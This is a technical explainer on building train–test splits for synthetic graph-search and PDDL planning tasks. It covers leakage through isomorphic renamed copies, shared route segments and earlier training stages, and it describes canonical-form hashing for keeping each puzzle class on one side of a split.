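# Train–test splits for synthetic planning tasks: instance size, graph isomorphism and length generalization

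## Synthetic planning tasks and what a held-out test can show

A synthetic planning task is a set of puzzles that a computer program generates and solves. Each puzzle has a starting position, a goal and a known shortest way from one to the other. Researchers train small language models on thousands or millions of these puzzles and their solutions, then test them on puzzles held out of training. The models are mostly transformers, the kind of neural network behind commercial chatbots, but they are far smaller and are trained only on the puzzles. The results are evidence about how such networks learn, but much weaker evidence about what the large models of 2026 can do.

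The split is the rule that assigns each puzzle to training or testing, and a test score means little unless you know that rule. A network that searches the graph and a network that uses a shortcut that happens to work on the generator's puzzles can both score 99% on one test set but get very different scores on another.

### A six-node example

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them, called edges. For example, a graph might have six nodes, A to F, and six edges: A–B, A–C, B–D, B–E, D–E and D–F. If the start is A and the goal is F, the shortest route is A, B, D, F. A longer route is A, B, E, D, F, and node C is a dead end. The graph, start, goal and solution together make one instance. The start and goal alone are the query, and this graph allows thirty queries.

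A language model reads a sequence of tokens, so the program writes the graph as a line of text. It lists the edges in random order (B D, A C, D F, A B, E D, B E) with a marker after each pair, then adds a marker that opens the query, followed by A and F. The correct continuation is A B D F. *Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) used nearly this format for graphs of up to ten nodes. The model writes the path one node at a time, with no scratch work, so it has to choose B over C before it writes the nodes that follow.

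Several measurements describe how hard an instance is:

- **Path length** is the number of edges on a shortest path from start to goal, here 3. (Cohen and colleagues count nodes, which would make it 4.)
- **Diameter** is the largest shortest-path distance between any two connected nodes. Here it is 4, from C to F.
- **Lookahead** is how many steps a solver must search from the start before it can tell the right first move from the wrong ones. Here it is 1, because a single step shows that C leads nowhere.

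*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) defines lookahead for directed acyclic graphs as min{|P|, max |S<sub>i</sub>|}, where P is the path to the goal and the S<sub>i</sub> are the other paths from the start that share no later node with P. With the example's edges pointing away from A, the lookahead is min{3, 1} = 1, so a long path can still have an easy first move. Replacing C with a dead-end chain of three nodes raises the lookahead to 3 without changing the path length.

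Renaming every node to the next letter, with F becoming A, makes the edge list look quite different and changes the answer to B C E A, but the puzzle is the same. Two instances are isomorphic if renaming the nodes of one can make it identical to the other, including its start and goal. An isomorphism class contains all the instances that are isomorphic to one another. The example has 720 possible namings, 720 edge orders and two ways to write each of its six edges, so this one puzzle can be written as more than 33 million token sequences. A program can recognise them all as the same puzzle by converting each one to a canonical form, a standard labelling shared by the whole class.

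A graph family is the set of graphs that one generator produces. The Erdős–Rényi generator joins each pair of nodes independently with a fixed probability. Other generators make chains, or stars in which several chains extend from the start node.

### Mazes, blocks and grippers

A grid maze is a graph whose nodes are cells and whose edges are open passages. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) trains models to take a shuffled list of connected cells, an origin and a target, and continue with the path. One of the paper's generators carves mazes without loops, so only one route joins any two cells. Another starts from such a maze and opens extra passages with probability 0.1, which can create loops. The two generators produce different graph families, even though both outputs look like mazes.

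Other tasks come from classical planning, whose standard notation is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL domain lists the possible kinds of fact and action, and an instance lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner, 2026) gives an example from Blocksworld, the block-stacking domain. Block 3 sits on block 2, which sits on block 1, and the goal is to have block 1 on block 2. Solving it takes six actions because each of the three blocks has to be lifted once and put down once. In Gripper, another common domain, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another.

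These are path problems too. Each state of the world is a node, each action is an edge, and a plan is a path. Here, though, the prompt never lists the graph, which grows very quickly with the number of objects.

In PDDL domains, a test can also accept either any valid plan or only an optimal one. Gripper has a simple optimal method, which is to fill both grippers, cross, drop and return. *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (Fritzsche, Gestrin and Seipp, 2025) notes that finding the shortest Blocksworld plan is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large instances. Yet putting every block on the table and then building the goal tower never takes more than twice as many moves as the shortest plan. A model that does this produces valid plans but would fail a test that accepts only optimal ones.

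### Why interpretability researchers use these puzzles

Interpretability researchers try to work out what computation a trained network performs. Planning puzzles suit this work partly because it is always clear which answers are correct. Cohen and colleagues computed every shortest path for each query and gave a model credit for any of them. Fritzsche and colleagues kept their training instances small enough to enumerate every reachable state.

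Data are also very easy to generate. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* trained one set of models on 883 million examples each, generating the examples during training and reserving the first batches for testing.

Synthetic planning tasks are attractive mainly because graph search has well-understood algorithms that researchers can compare with a network's internals. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer model to find the path from the root of a 16-node binary tree to one of its leaves. They proposed that the first layer gathers each edge into a single token position, and that each later layer climbs one edge up the tree from the goal. If so, a layer's output should depend only on which node the climb has reached by that layer. To test this, they replaced a layer's output with its output on a different tree where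 the climb would reach the same node at that layer. The model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges, which is strong evidence that it uses the proposed algorithm on those paths.

Evidence about what a network represents is weaker than this, but still useful. Ivanitskiy and colleagues reconstructed a maze's walls from a model's internal state at a single token. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) describes later studies that used the same maze-generating software and found similar internal maps. A search algorithm would need a map of the maze, but a heuristic could also use one.

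### Why a random split is ambiguous

The usual way to test a model is a random split. The researcher generates a pool of instances, shuffles it, and uses perhaps 80% for training and the rest for testing. Because both sets follow the same distribution, the test score is a fair estimate of how the model will do on further instances from the same generator, which is enough for some purposes. But the score is weak evidence of how the model gets its answers, because a lookup table, a heuristic and a correct algorithm can all score well.

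A lookup table that stores training instances with their answers can solve any test instance that repeats one of them. Fritzsche and colleagues checked for such repeats in the published data for PlanGPT, an earlier planning transformer, in Visitall, a domain where an agent must visit every cell of a grid. Of 6,231 test files, 1,931 (31%) had exact duplicates in the training set, so a table could have answered them without planning. This is leakage, which means that the training set contains information that lets a model answer a test instance without the ability under test. PlanGPT also relied on location names that contained grid coordinates. When Fritzsche and colleagues replaced these with random names, the share of problems it solved fell from 93.8% to zero. They tried only one renaming, but the drop is so large that trying a second is hardly necessary.

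A large number of possible instances does not rule out every form of memorisation. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that their model could not have reached 99.7% on 15,000 unseen trees by memorisation, because it was trained on only 150,000 of about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible labelled trees. Their formula for that total is 16! × C(15), where C(15) is the fifteenth Catalan number. This rules out a table of exact token sequences, but the factor 16!, about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup>, counts only ways of naming the nodes, so the number of structurally different trees is far smaller.

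A heuristic is a rule that is often right on the training distribution but not correct in general. One example is to move to the goal if it is adjacent, and otherwise to the unvisited neighbour with the most edges. In the six-node example, this rule gives the correct path, A, B, D, F. But for the path from B to C in the same graph, it moves to D first, while the correct path is B, A, C. On a family of graphs where nodes with many edges usually lie on short paths, such a rule would do well on any random split.

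In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to predict which pairs of nodes in a 20-node graph are connected by a path. The models got almost every held-out random graph entirely right. On graphs made of two separate chains, or two separate fully linked clusters, they got almost none entirely right. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to a shortcut based on node degree, the number of edges at each node. Two nodes with many edges are usually connected in a random graph, so the models predict a path between them.

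Even when no test graph is isomorphic to a training graph, high accuracy does not show that a model has learned a correct algorithm. Cohen and colleagues started from about 12 million graphs, no two of them isomorphic, and tested their model only on graphs outside the training set. It scored 99.42%. They then wrote down an approximate rule suggested by the model's internals, which greedily picks each next step using a measure of distance between edges. The rule scored 99.32% when run without a neural network. It is not guaranteed to find the shortest path, but it scored only 0.1 percentage points below the model and less than one point below what a correct algorithm would score.

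Average accuracy on a random split can also hide failures on rare instances. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reports that in a simple random family, most instances have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and larger values are exponentially rarer. A model trained on that family had low accuracy at a lookahead of 5, even though its training data included such instances. A test set from the same generator would contain very few of them.

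The most direct demonstration of the ambiguity comes from outside planning. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well: the string has as many opening as closing brackets, or the brackets nest properly. All 270 models scored at least 99% on held-out strings of the same kind as the training data, so these scores could not show how the models would differ on strings with equal counts but bad nesting. On those strings, some models followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A few used only the first bracket, although that rule could not have produced a score of 99% on the earlier held-out strings. Which rule a model followed depended partly on its random initialisation.

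Researchers who look inside the network still need better tests. *Position* (2026) argues that a proposed mechanism checked only on familiar data can be an artefact of that data. It recommends testing on new distributions where the supposed mechanism would still work but the competing shortcuts would fail.

### A working definition of "algorithmic"

A model solves a task algorithmically over a stated range of instances if it uses one procedure that gives the correct answer for every instance in that range. The planning literature has a similar standard. In *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025), a policy solves a collection of instances only if it solves each one. Aichmüller and colleagues use "general policy" for a policy that solves any instance of a domain without search.

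The words "one procedure" exclude a lookup table, which could answer every case in a small enough range correctly but has a separate entry for each. The word "every" excludes heuristics. The range has to be stated because any fixed network fails beyond some point, and its depth alone limits the distances it can handle. In Brinkmann and colleagues' model, climbing from the goal explains the answers on paths of up to five edges. On longer paths, the model also combines partial routes from elsewhere in the tree and, as a fallback, favours children that are not leaves, so it would be odd to call it simply algorithmic or simply heuristic.

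Trained networks make occasional errors, so a requirement to solve "every" instance needs a tolerance, preferably chosen before the test. The pattern of errors matters as much as their number. Cohen and colleagues found that their model failed mostly on queries with many nearly shortest paths, as one would expect from an approximate rule but not from random slips. Some domains also have no compact procedure to find, and Aichmüller and colleagues include the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban among them. Failure in such a domain is weak evidence about whether a model could learn an algorithm where one exists.

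### Four properties to hold out

A designer who wants more than a random split can hold out four properties of an instance. The order of these decisions matters because each one constrains the later ones.

1. **Graph identity.** Decide which instances count as the same puzzle, and keep all versions of a puzzle on one side of the split. If copies cross over, every later test inherits the leak.
2. **Size.** Choose how many nodes, blocks or balls the training instances may have, and test on more. Fritzsche and colleagues trained on Blocksworld problems with 4, 6 and 7 blocks and tested extrapolation on 9 to 17. Size comes before path length because a shortest path in a graph of *n* nodes has at most *n* − 1 edges.
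3. **Path length.** Within a fixed size, train on short solutions and test on long ones. In the six-node graph, that could mean training on queries up to three edges apart and keeping back the query from C to F. Lookahead needs recording separately, since it can stay at 1 while paths grow.
4. **Structure.** Test on another graph family, or on a new combination of familiar parts. This comes last because a new family tends to change path lengths and lookahead as well, and a designer can hold those steady only after choosing their ranges.

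Ye and colleagues' two-chain test rules out size and path length as explanations for the collapse, which leaves the structure of the graphs. The chains have 20 nodes in total, as the training graphs did, and connected nodes are at most nine edges apart, a distance that a two-layer model can handle in theory.

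## Choosing the unit to hold out: query, route, map or graph

The designer of a split must first decide what to keep from appearing in both the training and test sets. If only the query is held out, the model may have trained on hundreds of other queries in the same graph. If the whole graph is held out, the model has to handle edges it has never seen. The available choices depend on where the model gets the graph from.

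### Graph in the weights or graph in the prompt

*ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on routes through a single directed graph of 100 to 500 nodes. Each training line gives a start, a goal and a route between them, while the test prompt gives only the start and goal. Any valid route counts as correct, even if it is not the shortest. The prompt doesn't describe the graph, so the model has to store the edges in its weights. The test can therefore hold out only queries (start–goal pairs), because the model would have no way of knowing the edges of a new graph.

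In the six-node example, by contrast, the prompt lists the edges, so every instance can have its own graph, and the test graphs can be ones that did not appear in training.

Results from models given a new graph in each prompt are poor evidence about models that store a single graph in their weights, and vice versa. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) tested both settings in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, using the path-star graph, in which many chains of equal length extend from a central root. The model receives a leaf, the last node of a chain, and has to write the route to it from the root. When each prompt contained a new graph, a transformer trained in the usual way picked a chain at random, even on small graphs of the same shape as those in training. When the transformer instead stored one graph of 10,000 chains in its weights and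 trained on the routes to 75% of the leaves, it found the route to as many as 100% of the rest.

A model can also store several separate graphs in its weights, each with its own node names. Each of these is a map. That gives five possible units:

| Unit held out | What success shows with the graph in the weights | What success shows with the graph in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The model has more than a table of whole answers, but it may be copying part of a training route | The same, and it may also know the graph from training and ignore the edge list |
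| Query and its reverse | It is not just reading the stored answer to the reversed query backwards | The same |
| Route | It can join edges or short pieces into a route that no training example contains | The same, though it may still know the graph |
| Map | It can find routes on a map whose edges it knows but where it has never trained on a solved query | Does not arise |
| Graph | Impossible | It can work from the edges in the prompt, by an algorithm or by a heuristic |

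When the prompt contains the graph, holding out the graph also holds out its queries and routes, as long as the designer catches copies with renamed nodes. There is rarely a reason to hold out anything smaller. If the model instead stores the graph in its weights, the designer has to separate queries that share nodes and edges, which is much harder.

### One training route answers many queries

Any part of a shortest path is itself a shortest path between its two ends, because a shorter route between them would shorten the whole path too. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, write this as ShortestPath(*i*, *j*) = ShortestPath(*i*, *k*) ∘ ShortestPath(*k*, *j*), where *k* is any node on the path and ∘ joins two paths. So a training route from *a* to *c* through *b* contains the answer to the query *a* to *b*, even if that query never appears in training.

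A graph with nodes P, Q, R, S and T and edges P–Q, Q–R, R–S and R–T has 20 possible queries, counting P to S and S to P separately. If the designer trains only on the route P Q R S and tests on the other 19 queries, the training set already contains the answers to 11 of them. Five come from reading the route forwards (P to Q, P to R, Q to R, Q to S and R to S), and six come from reading it backwards.

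Dropping every training route that passes through both the start and the goal of any test query, in either order, prevents this. (With one-way edges, only routes that reach the start before the goal need to be dropped.) If P to R is the test query, the rule removes the routes between P and R, P and S, and P and T, six queries counting both directions. The other 14 still cover all four edges. The training data includes P–Q and Q–R but no route that contains both P and R, so the model has to join the pieces itself.

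The rule matches a definition from reinforcement learning on recorded trajectories. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) defines combinatorial generalisation as connecting a state to a goal when the two never occur together in one training trajectory, but pieces of different trajectories can be joined into a path between them.

The rule removes many routes from training if the test queries are numerous and scattered. A route with *L* edges links *L*(*L* + 1)/2 pairs of nodes, and it can stay in training only if none of those pairs is a test query. If a random 20% of pairs are test queries, about 26% of three-edge routes survive, but only 3.5% of five-edge routes and almost no ten-edge routes. The split therefore also shifts the training set toward shorter routes. With 1% of pairs held out, more than half of the ten-edge routes survive.

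An alternative is to reduce overlap without forbidding it. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate cyberattacks, generates many random splits of the routes in a graph, scores each pair of training and test routes by the edges they share, and keeps the split with the lowest total. However, the score is zero for two routes with no common edge but can be negative for two routes that share an edge and otherwise differ, so the split with the lowest total may not have the least overlap. A plain count of shared edges would be safer.

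Reversed queries also need care wherever edges run both ways. Tong and colleagues define disjoint training and test sets by ordered pairs, so the query from P to S could be in the training set and the query from S to P in the test set. Their own tests avoid the problem because they use either separate maps or routes longer than any in training. A language model may be bad at using the reverse of a route it saw in training. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found it important to train on each edge of their large graphs in both directions, because models that learn to produce B after A often cannot produce A after B (the "reversal curse"). But a designer cannot count on this weakness, and it is usually easy to keep both directions of a query on the same side of the split.

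### How much a leaked ending helps

The *ALPINE* experiments give some idea of how much models depend on these leaks. Wang and colleagues sorted their test queries into four degrees:

- **Degree 0:** a training route to the same goal passes through the start on its way.
- **Degree 1:** no such route exists for the start, but one does for a node that is one step from it.
- **Degree 2:** the start is one step from a node whose query to the goal has degree 1.
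- **Degree 3 or more:** everything else.

*Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as over 90% accuracy on degrees 0 and 1 and about 60% on degree 2. Models with up to six layers and six attention heads still did much worse on the higher degrees in most cases.

*ALPINE* also offers an explanation, based on a simplified one-layer transformer. When that model is at node *i* and heading for goal *j*, its score for moving to node *k* is

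score(*k*) = W<sup>M</sup>[*i*, *k*] + W<sup>V</sup>[*j*, *k*].

Training raises W<sup>M</sup>[*i*, *k*] relative to the other entries if some training route goes directly from *i* to *k*. It does the same for W<sup>V</sup>[*j*, *k*] if *k* comes after the start on some training route to the goal *j*. Otherwise, W<sup>V</sup>[*j*, *k*] keeps falling. A node that can reach the goal but never did so in training therefore gets no higher a W<sup>V</sup> weight than a node that cannot reach it.

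In this model, only the end of a training route leaks into the test set. Training on the route P Q R S helps with the query Q to S, which has the same goal. It does not help the model learn W<sup>V</sup>[R, *k*], which the query P to R depends on, because R was not the goal. A larger model might also use the beginning of the route, so the rule above covers both parts.

Leakage may not explain the whole gap between degrees, since queries of degree 2 may also be harder for other reasons, such as few training routes visiting their start nodes. But the gap is large enough that a test set without such queries is hard to interpret, and a random draw can easily produce such a test set. In their Blocksworld experiment, Wang and colleagues treated the 73 arrangements of four blocks as nodes, drew 80% of all pairs for training and tested on the other 20%. Accuracy was close to 100%, but no test query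 had degree 2 or more. Blocksworld moves can also be undone, so if the draw treated the two directions of a pair as separate queries, about 80% of the test queries had their reverse in training.

### Shared beginnings against separate branches

Noroozizadeh and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison that kept the graphs and edges the same and changed only the split. Their tree-star graph has thousands of branches leaving the root, and every later node except the leaves has two children. The model again receives a leaf and writes the route to it from the root.

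The "split at leaf" reserves some leaves for testing, so a test route can share its beginning with training routes. The "split at first token" reserves whole branches, so a test route shares only the root with any training route. In both cases the model also trained on every edge in the graph as a separate two-node example. The chance level is one divided by the number of leaves.

| Branches | Nodes per route | Chance | Accuracy, split at leaf | Accuracy, split at first token |
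|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6 | 0.003% | 96% | 12% |
| 5,000 | 4 | 0.005% | 88% | 4% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.003% | 100% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.003% | 100% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.001% | 100% | 55% |

Removing the shared beginnings lowers accuracy by 9 to 84 percentage points. The models scored 100% on both splits when they had to write the route from the leaf back to the root, so forgotten edges do not explain the drop. Writing the route in that direction involves no choices, since each node has only one parent.

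The split at leaf is so forgiving because test routes overlap heavily with training routes. Suppose 75% of the leaves are in training, as in the path-star experiments. Even in a branch with only four leaves, a given test route has a 98% chance of sharing the branch with at least one training route. The test leaf's sibling also has a 75% chance of being a training leaf, in which case the two routes differ only in their last node. A model can therefore do well by attaching a new leaf to a route it learned in training.

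Success on the split at the first token is much stronger evidence that the model can build a route from separate edges. However, chance is so low that an accuracy of only 4% is 800 times higher, which rules out guessing but still means that the model gets most routes wrong. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also note that training and test routes overlap in an earlier experiment that held out node pairs, from *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers* (2024).

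A split by route rules out copying, but even a perfect score with separate branches would not show that the model searches the graph. A transformer represents each node as a list of numbers called an embedding. In the path-star models, the embeddings of a leaf and of the first node on its chain were closer together than those of nodes on different chains. The model could therefore find the first step by choosing the root's neighbour whose embedding was closest to the leaf's, without following the chain.

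### Exposure in earlier training stages

Many models train in stages, for example on raw walks through a graph and then on solved queries. A split that covers only the last stage can leak test data through the earlier ones. The supposedly unseen maps of Tong and colleagues, for instance, had appeared in pretraining walks. A model that stores the graph in its weights has to learn the edges during training, so "unseen" can mean only that it never trained on a solved query from that map, and a paper should state this.

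The severity of a leak depends on how much of the answer the earlier data contain. Random walks contain many short solutions by accident. On an open square grid, a walk of *k* random steps is a shortest path if it never uses two opposite directions, which happens with probability (4 × 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 4)/4<sup>*k*</sup>. That is 75% for two steps, 12% for five and 0.4% for ten. Pretraining on walks is therefore a serious leak for short test queries but a negligible one for long queries, at least if only complete answers count as leaks.

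Single edges contain the least information, but even they can matter. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained path-star models on edges alone, the embeddings of leaves and first nodes still moved together. The models may have learned most of what they needed for the held-out routes before they trained on any route.

Reinforcement learning raises a different problem, because the model produces its own training data. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on sample routes and then rewarded it for correct routes of its own. The model never received a test pair as a query in either stage, but a route it writes for a training query can still pass through both ends of a test pair. They also prove that policy gradient, with a reward of 1 for a correct route and 0 otherwise and no penalty for drifting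 from the starting model, has the same loss as fine-tuning on the model's own correct routes. A leaked route is therefore as harmful when the model wrote it as when it was in the original data. The designer should check each generated route before the model trains on it, and drop those that break the hold-out rule.

### Split first, generate queries afterwards

The easiest mistake is to split a pool of solved instances at random. *Benefits and Pitfalls* first divides the pairs between training and test, then samples ten routes for each training pair. If it had instead pooled the routes for all pairs and put a random 80% into training, all but about one in two million test routes would have had another route for the same pair in training.

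For every unit, the designer can fix the split before sampling the training data. If the graph is in the prompt, the designer assigns each graph and its renamed copies to either training or test, then draws queries from it. If the graph is in the weights, the designer chooses the test queries or branches, samples training routes, drops those that break the hold-out rule, and checks that every edge still appears in training. If more training data is needed later, the generator can draw new queries from the training side under the same rule without changing the test set.

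## Finding isomorphic copies on both sides of a split

To keep every renamed copy of a graph on one side of a split, a program has to detect the copies, which it cannot do by comparing text. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to find the path with the lowest total edge weight through layered graphs, where each edge leads from one layer of nodes to the next. They removed repeated token sequences but allowed graphs that differ only by a permutation of nodes, and put 90% of the sequences into training.

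The smallest graphs from their generator have a start, a goal and two nodes in between, with four edges that each have an integer weight from 1 to 5, so there are 5<sup>4</sup> = 625 possible sequences. In 600 of them, swapping the two middle nodes gives a different sequence for the same puzzle. If the pool contains all 625, a test sequence of this size has about an 86% chance of having its isomorphic copy in the training set. Such copies are very rare for large graphs with many layers, so the leak probably affects only a small part of their test set, but in other graph families it can affect the whole test set.

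### Six shapes, 38 graphs

The *n* nodes of a graph can be named in *n*! ways, but some of these give the same graph. For example, reversing the names along an undirected chain leaves its edges unchanged. Such a renaming is called an automorphism. Every graph has at least one, the renaming that changes nothing. The number of different named graphs in an isomorphism class is *n*! divided by the number of automorphisms.

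Four nodes can form 38 different connected graphs, which have only six shapes:

| Shape | Edges | Automorphisms | Named graphs | Possible edge lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 3 | 2 | 12 | 576 |
| Triangle with a tail | 4 | 2 | 12 | 4,608 |
| Square with one diagonal | 5 | 4 | 6 | 23,040 |
| Star | 3 | 6 | 4 | 192 |
| Square | 4 | 8 | 3 | 1,152 |
| All nodes linked | 6 | 24 | 1 | 46,080 |

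The last column also counts the orders of the edges and the two ways to write each edge. The six shapes have 75,648 edge lists in total, so removing identical strings removes very few isomorphic copies.

Suppose the designer sorts every edge list, which leaves 38 distinct strings, and then randomly assigns 30 graphs to training and 8 to testing. A test graph has a renamed copy in training unless every other member of its class is also in the test set. A 12-member class can't fit in the test set, which holds only eight graphs. The square has two other copies, and both join it in the test set with probability 7/37 × 6/36, or about 3%. Only the fully linked graph has no copies. On average, about 97% of test graphs have a renamed copy in training.

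Adding a query to each graph gives 12 start–goal pairs per graph, or 456 named instances in total, which fall into 23 isomorphism classes of 12 or 24 members. In a random 80/20 split, the chance that a given test instance has no renamed copy in training is less than one in ten million.

If the designer assigns whole classes instead, the test set gets about five of the 23. A program could write those five as thousands of strings, but they would still be only five puzzles. A paper should therefore report the number of test classes as well as the number of test strings, especially for small graphs. *From Sequence to Structure* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers to find small patterns such as triangles in more than five million directed graphs of 4 to 16 nodes, and made sure that no test graph was isomorphic to a training graph. But there are only 218 different directed graphs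 with four nodes, up to renaming, so results at that size can rest on a few dozen test graphs.

### The leak rate for any generator

Let *p<sub>c</sub>* be the probability that one draw from the generator belongs to class *c*, and let *N* be the number of independent training draws. The expected share of test instances with a copy in training is

leak rate = Σ<sub>c</sub> *p<sub>c</sub>* (1 − (1 − *p<sub>c</sub>*)<sup>*N*</sup>).

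The first factor is the chance that a test instance belongs to class *c*, and the bracket is the chance that at least one training instance does too. For the four-node graphs with 30 training draws, the formula gives 97.7%, slightly more than before because independent draws can also repeat a graph exactly.

For general random graphs, the leak rate falls quickly as the graphs get larger. There are 112 isomorphism classes of connected six-node graphs, and a million training draws will cover all of them. With ten nodes, there are 11.7 million classes, and a million draws give a leak rate of about 10% if every labeled graph is equally likely. With 20 nodes, there are so many classes that the rate is practically zero.

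Narrower graph families leak at much larger sizes. Brinkmann and colleagues trained on 150,000 binary trees, but there are only 24,631 shapes of rooted tree with 16 nodes and at most two children per node. Each has at most eight leaves that could be the goal, so there are at most 197,048 classes. The formula then gives a leak rate of at least 53%, whichever shapes the generator favours. Their experiment of swapping layer outputs is therefore better evidence than their test score that the model uses an algorithm, because it tests the computation directly, even when a test tree is isomorphic to a training tree.

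The path-star graph is the extreme case. It has *k* arms of length *L*, with the start at the centre and the goal at the tip of one arm. For fixed *k* and *L*, any two instances are isomorphic, because we can match their centres, then their goal arms node by node, then their remaining arms in any order. The whole family is therefore a single class with *p<sub>c</sub>* = 1, and in any random split, even one with a single training instance, every test instance has an isomorphic copy in the training set.

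A check for identical strings would miss isomorphic copies. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) draws node names from a pool of 100. A star with five arms of four edges each has 21 nodes, so its nodes can be named in more than 4 × 10<sup>39</sup> ways, and exact repeats almost never occur.

### Assigning whole classes to one side

The following procedure keeps each class together:

1. **Colour the start and the goal.** Give the start one colour, the goal another and all other nodes a third, so that two instances match only if their starts and goals match too.
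2. **Compute a canonical form.** A program such as nauty renumbers the nodes in a standard way that does not depend on their original names, and the renumbered edges are then sorted.
3. **Hash the result.** A hash function turns the sorted list into a short fixed-length number.
4. **Let the hash choose the side.** For example, hashes that end in 0 or 1 go to the test set, and the rest go to training.

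Because the hash alone determines which side of the split a puzzle belongs to, the generator does not need a list of earlier instances. It can make puzzles during training and discard any that belong to the test side. The exact-match filter in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* also works during training, but it does not catch renamed copies.

The colours define what counts as the same puzzle. On graphs with two-way edges, giving the start and goal the same colour puts each query in the same group as its reverse. Using no colours puts all the queries on a graph in one group, which is the right choice if the designer wants to hold out whole graphs. Because nauty colours only nodes, the program can represent edge costs by putting a node in the middle of each edge and colouring that node by the edge's cost.

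Names should stay in the comparison if they refer to something real. *GraphInfer-Bench* (2026) cuts small graphs out of large ones and identifies some of them by the set of original node numbers. This catches a sample whose nodes have been renumbered, but it keeps two samples of the same shape if they contain different nodes. Keeping both would be wrong for puzzles with arbitrary names. The benchmark correctly removes duplicates before it draws the random split. In one domain, this removed 780 samples from a single task.

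### Copies among planning states

Objects in PDDL problems usually have arbitrary names too. Fritzsche and colleagues calculate that eight objects of one type with eight available names give 8! = 40,320 versions of the same task. The facts in the initial state and the goal can also be listed in any order, which multiplies that number.

A PDDL state is a list of facts, so it has to be converted into a graph before nauty can process it. *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies* (Drexler, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a conversion that creates one node for each object. Each fact then adds one node per argument, coloured by the relation and the argument's position. For example, the fact that block 3 is on block 2 adds a node "on, 1" linked to block 3 and a node "on, 2" linked to block 2, and these two new nodes are linked to each other. Goal facts use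 separate relation names, so the comparison includes the goal. The paper proves that two states are isomorphic exactly when their graphs are.

They also prove that isomorphic states within a problem have the same optimal cost, meaning that their shortest plans are equally long. If an action leads from one state to another, the same action with renamed objects leads between the renamed states. Renaming also preserves whether the goal holds, so renaming the objects in an optimal plan for one state gives an optimal plan for its copy. Renamed copies are therefore a leak even in tests that accept only optimal plans.

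Gripper shows how large the effect can be. If the goal is to move all *n* balls to room B, a state's class depends only on how many balls are in room A, how many the robot holds and which room the robot is in. For each of the robot's two possible rooms, there are *n* + 1 ways to distribute the balls if it holds none, *n* if it holds one and *n* − 1 if it holds two. That makes 2(3*n*) = 6*n* classes, whereas the number of states grows exponentially. With ten balls, 68,608 states fall into 60 classes.

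Drexler and colleagues measured the reduction in ten sets of training problems, including these:

| Domain | States | Classes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, clear one block | 30,540 | 86 | 355 times |
| Delivery | 411,720 | 3,346 | 123 times |
| Blocksworld, three-action version | 145,680 | 4,901 | 30 times |
| Gripper | 1,084 | 90 | 12 times |
| Miconic (lifts) | 32,400 | 12,339 | 2.6 times |
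| Visitall | 476,766 | 402,880 | 1.2 times |

Visitall has few copies because its locations form a grid, and few renamings preserve the links between them.

The count of 4,901 Blocksworld classes covers all the problems together. The paper also gives a count of about 133,000 classes for the same states, which appears to treat each problem separately. If it does, most copies are in different problem files, and a random split by file would leave many of them on both sides. Checking for them is quick, and raised preprocessing time for this set from 103 to 213 seconds.

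### Exact tools and faster hashes

For small puzzles, an exact tool such as nauty is usually fast enough. No known method is guaranteed to be fast on every large graph, but hard cases are rare in practice.

A Weisfeiler–Leman hash is simpler. Each node starts with a colour, and in every round it gets a new colour based on its old one and its neighbours' colours. After several rounds, the hash records how many nodes have each colour. Node names don't affect the colours, so isomorphic graphs always get the same hash.

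Some non-isomorphic graphs also get the same hash. One example is a pair of six-node graphs. The first is two triangles, with each node linked to the matching node in the other triangle. The second is two groups of three nodes, with each node linked to all three nodes in the other group. Every node in both graphs has three neighbours, so all the nodes keep the same colour. Giving the start node its own colour separates this pair, because two of its neighbours are linked to each other in the first graph but not in the second. The method never confuses two non-isomorphic trees.

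Such a collision is harmless to a split because both puzzles go to the same side. It does harm if the designer deletes one puzzle as a duplicate or reuses its stored solution for the other. Drexler and colleagues found collisions in 7 of 18 domains. In one colliding Logistics pair, the optimal plans take 2 and 8 actions. But collisions were rare even in the worst domain, Satellite, which had 5,304 colliding pairs among about eight million classes. A stronger version of the method, which colours pairs of nodes, had no collisions in any domain.

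A "canonical" form that changes when the nodes are renamed is dangerous because it lets copies of a graph cross the split. This happens, for example, if a program sorts nodes by number of edges and breaks ties by their original names. *Weisfeiler-Leman Is Incomplete on Simple Spectrum Graphs, so Canonicalize Them* (2026) tests for this by renaming the nodes of 200 molecular graphs five times each and counting how often a method's output fails to match. Two approximate methods failed in 68–77% of trials. These methods standardise a graph's eigenvectors and are not meant for removing duplicates, but any program that builds a split should pass the same test.

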